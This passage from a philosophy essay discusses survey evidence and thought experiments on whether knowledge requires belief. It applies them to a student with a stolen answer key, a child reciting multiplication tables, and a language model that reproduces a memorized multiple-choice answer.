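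Another explanation is that people use "know" loosely for machines. Gruber (2023), in *Either you know or you've gotta believe*, describes Bernard Williams's example of a machine that works out true messages from evidence. One could say that the machine knows the train timetable, but only in the sense that it has the information. The survey doesn't show whether people who credited the register with knowledge meant more than that.

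In *Belief through thick and thin*, Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2013) defend the entailment thesis by separating two kinds of belief. Someone who thinly believes p represents p as true and stores it as information. Thick belief adds some emotional or practical commitment, such as being glad that p, openly endorsing it or promoting plans that make sense if p is true. They hold that knowledge requires only thin belief, and that people who denied that Karen believed had thick belief in mind.

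They gave Karen's story to 329 people in three versions. With the original story and question, 11 percent said she believed the earth revolves around the sun. When the story added that she had told her friends she couldn't deny the evidence, the figure was 61 percent. When the story stayed the same but the question was whether she thinks so "at least on some level", it was 66 percent. The share who said she knew without believing fell from 37 percent with the original question to 12 percent with the "some level" question. In Cassie's case, that share fell from 16 to 8 percent.

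The phrase "at least on some level" probably accounts for some of the result by itself. When Buckwalter and colleagues also added it to the question about knowledge, 80 percent said that Karen knew, compared with 47 percent without it. People seem more willing to attribute almost any mental state "on some level". Still, when both questions had the phrase, only 8 percent said that she knew but did not believe, so judgments about knowledge and belief tended to match when people applied the same low standard to both.

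They left out the cash register because it raises deep questions about what has a mind. Those questions are hard to avoid when discussing language models, and the surveys do little to answer them.

### When words and behaviour disagree

A much larger study, *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2017), examined whether people judge what someone believes by what they say or by what else they do. It presented a story in 17 languages to 5,788 people in 22 countries. After a brain injury, Don tells everyone that an impostor has replaced his wife. In one version he refuses to eat with her or share her bed, and in the other he goes on living with her as before.

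Of the 5,554 people who passed a comprehension check, 91 percent said that Don believed his wife was an impostor when his behaviour matched his words, and 80 percent said so when it didn't. In the mismatched version, the Iranian sample was divided, and only a narrow majority in Guangzhou attributed the belief to him. Rose and colleagues propose that people look first for a sincere assertion and, if they find one, disregard other behaviour. "Disregard" is a little strong, given the 11-point drop. The study used only one story, about a delusion, and people may judge delusions differently from ordinary opinions.

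Their proposal would help explain the verdicts on Kate, who never asserts that Elizabeth died in 1603 and tells herself that she is guessing. It also suggests that many people would attribute a belief to a model that wrote "Muscle is not a connective tissue" in a confident tone, even after seeing it get related questions wrong. They would be mistaken if the sentence was a memorized answer. People who trust Don's words assume that he is sincere and understands what he is saying, and either assumption may be false of the model.

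### What the surveys can settle

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel claim only that Radford's view isn't clearly contrary to common sense, and they have shown this. When they asked 40 people in general terms whether someone can know that something is true without believing it, 21 said yes. So a philosopher can no longer defend the entailment thesis just by calling it obvious.

The surveys can't refute the thesis that knowledge requires belief. In earlier studies, between 10 and 20 percent of people were willing to say that someone knew a falsehood, yet few philosophers have concluded that knowledge doesn't require truth. People may be speaking loosely, or using "believe" in a sense that the thesis doesn't concern. Its defenders may reply that "belief" can mean merely having information stored, but the thesis is then a much weaker claim than it first seemed.

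*Problematizing B Condition on Knowledge* (Schwitzgebel, 2013) finds some agreement behind these disputes. To know a fact, a person must register it in some way, but it needn't shape their thought and action as fully as a belief does. The requirement that the fact register is enough to distinguish the examinee from the pupil with the stolen key.

### Confidence without understanding

Jean lacks only confidence in his answer. He knows what it is to die, what a queen is and how years are numbered, so if he came to trust the answer, he could immediately work out that Elizabeth was dead by 1610. The pupil who answers "B" to the anatomy item may be completely confident, but he has no idea what connective tissue is, and more confidence wouldn't help him.

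Radford's argument therefore doesn't apply to the pupil. Radford argues from remembering to knowing, and the pupil remembers only that the answer is "B". By the same argument, the pupil knows that the answer is "B", but this isn't knowledge about muscle. The pupil also lacks a thin belief in the claim about muscle, because storing that claim as information requires representing it, and the pupil has stored only information about a letter and an answer key.

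If Radford is right, the fact that a memorized answer shows no belief doesn't prove that it shows no knowledge. But the argument from memorization also works for knowledge, if knowing that p requires grasping p. Philosophers who reject the entailment thesis can accept this requirement, and their examples mostly fit it. Moon discusses one from Katalin Farkas about Otto, who has severe memory loss and keeps important facts in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Farkas argues that we have better reason to say that Otto knows where the museum is than that he believes it, partly because he is a reliable informant. A pupil with an answer key in his pocket resembles Otto in some ways, but Otto understands his entry, which is why he can use it to get to the museum.

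Cassie, the border collie, is an exception because nothing in the story shows that she understands addition. She might have learned a separate number of barks for each question. Those who say she knows that 2 + 2 = 4 must either assume that she has some sense of number or mean only that she gives the right answer.

A pupil who only partly understands a sentence may still understand enough to believe what it says on a teacher's authority. If the teacher is reliable, the pupil can plausibly also know it.

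### Seven eights are fifty-six

Multiplication tables may seem to be a counterexample. A nine-year-old who says "fifty-six" when asked for seven times eight is usually repeating a memorized answer, but we readily say she knows it, and she seems to know it as securely as anything else she knows.

But she can do more than recite the line. She can lay out seven rows of eight counters and count them, or add eights until she reaches 56. She can tell that seven boxes of eight pencils hold the same number as eight boxes of seven. If she forgets what seven nines are, she can add seven to 56 and get 63. She can see that 56 pencils shared among seven children gives them eight each, and she would object if a shopkeeper charged her for 58.

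She answers from memory, without needing to do any of this, and her other abilities show that what she remembers is a fact about numbers. Suppose her teacher had mistakenly taught her that seven eights are 54. If she counted seven rows of eight, found 56 and decided that the sentence she had learned was wrong, she would have been treating it as a claim about how many there are. If she counted correctly but saw no conflict, she would have been treating the sentence only as the words to say when asked.

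A young child might learn "seven eights are fifty-six" as a nursery rhyme before she can count past twenty. She knows how the rhyme goes, but not yet that seven eights are fifty-six. She can come to know that when she later learns to multiply, even though the words of the rhyme stay the same.

A person can know something without her answer expressing that knowledge, just as she can believe something without her answer expressing that belief. A child who can multiply might still copy "56" from her neighbour's paper. But when the memorized line brings "fifty-six" to mind, her knowledge produces the answer.

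### Three things a correct answer might show

Calling all of these speakers knowledgeable, or none of them, hides a difference in what their correct answers reveal. Take the answer "B" to the anatomy item, whose second option is muscle. It might show that:

- the speaker knows that muscle is not a connective tissue
- the speaker knows that "B" is the accepted answer
- the speaker, or the machine, has information about muscle that other people can use

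A pupil with a reliable copy of the key knows the accepted answer but not the fact about muscle. Karen is a less obvious example of this. A reader of Schwitzgebel's post objected that she "knows the material", an idiom that doesn't imply she knows the earth goes round the sun. Some people who said Karen knew may have meant that she knew what her physics teacher would mark as correct. Karen does understand the claim, though, unlike the pupil, but she doesn't accept it.

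Having usable information requires less than either kind of knowledge. Even the printed key has it, though paper cannot know anything. A nurse who reads the question and sees "B" in the key can learn that muscle is not a connective tissue, which the pupil who stole the key does not know. This works only if whoever wrote the key got the anatomy right, and the nurse understands the question and has reason to trust the key. The cash register also provides usable information, because its figure depends on the prices and the customer knows what a total is.

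A person can know the accepted answer to an anatomy question without knowing the anatomy, and the reverse is also possible. If the answer key has a misprint, a pupil who copies it knows the accepted answer but will mislead anyone who relies on him about anatomy, while an anatomist who never sees the key may lose the mark despite knowing all about muscle.

When a language model outputs "B" only because the letter followed this item in its training text, the output doesn't show that the model knows anything about muscle. It doesn't clearly show that the model knows which answer is accepted either, since the model would have to represent "B" as the accepted answer and not just as the next token. But a person who asks the same question, with the options in the same order, can still learn the fact from the model if the answer in the training text came from someone who knew anatomy. The nurse learns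 the fact from the key in the same way.
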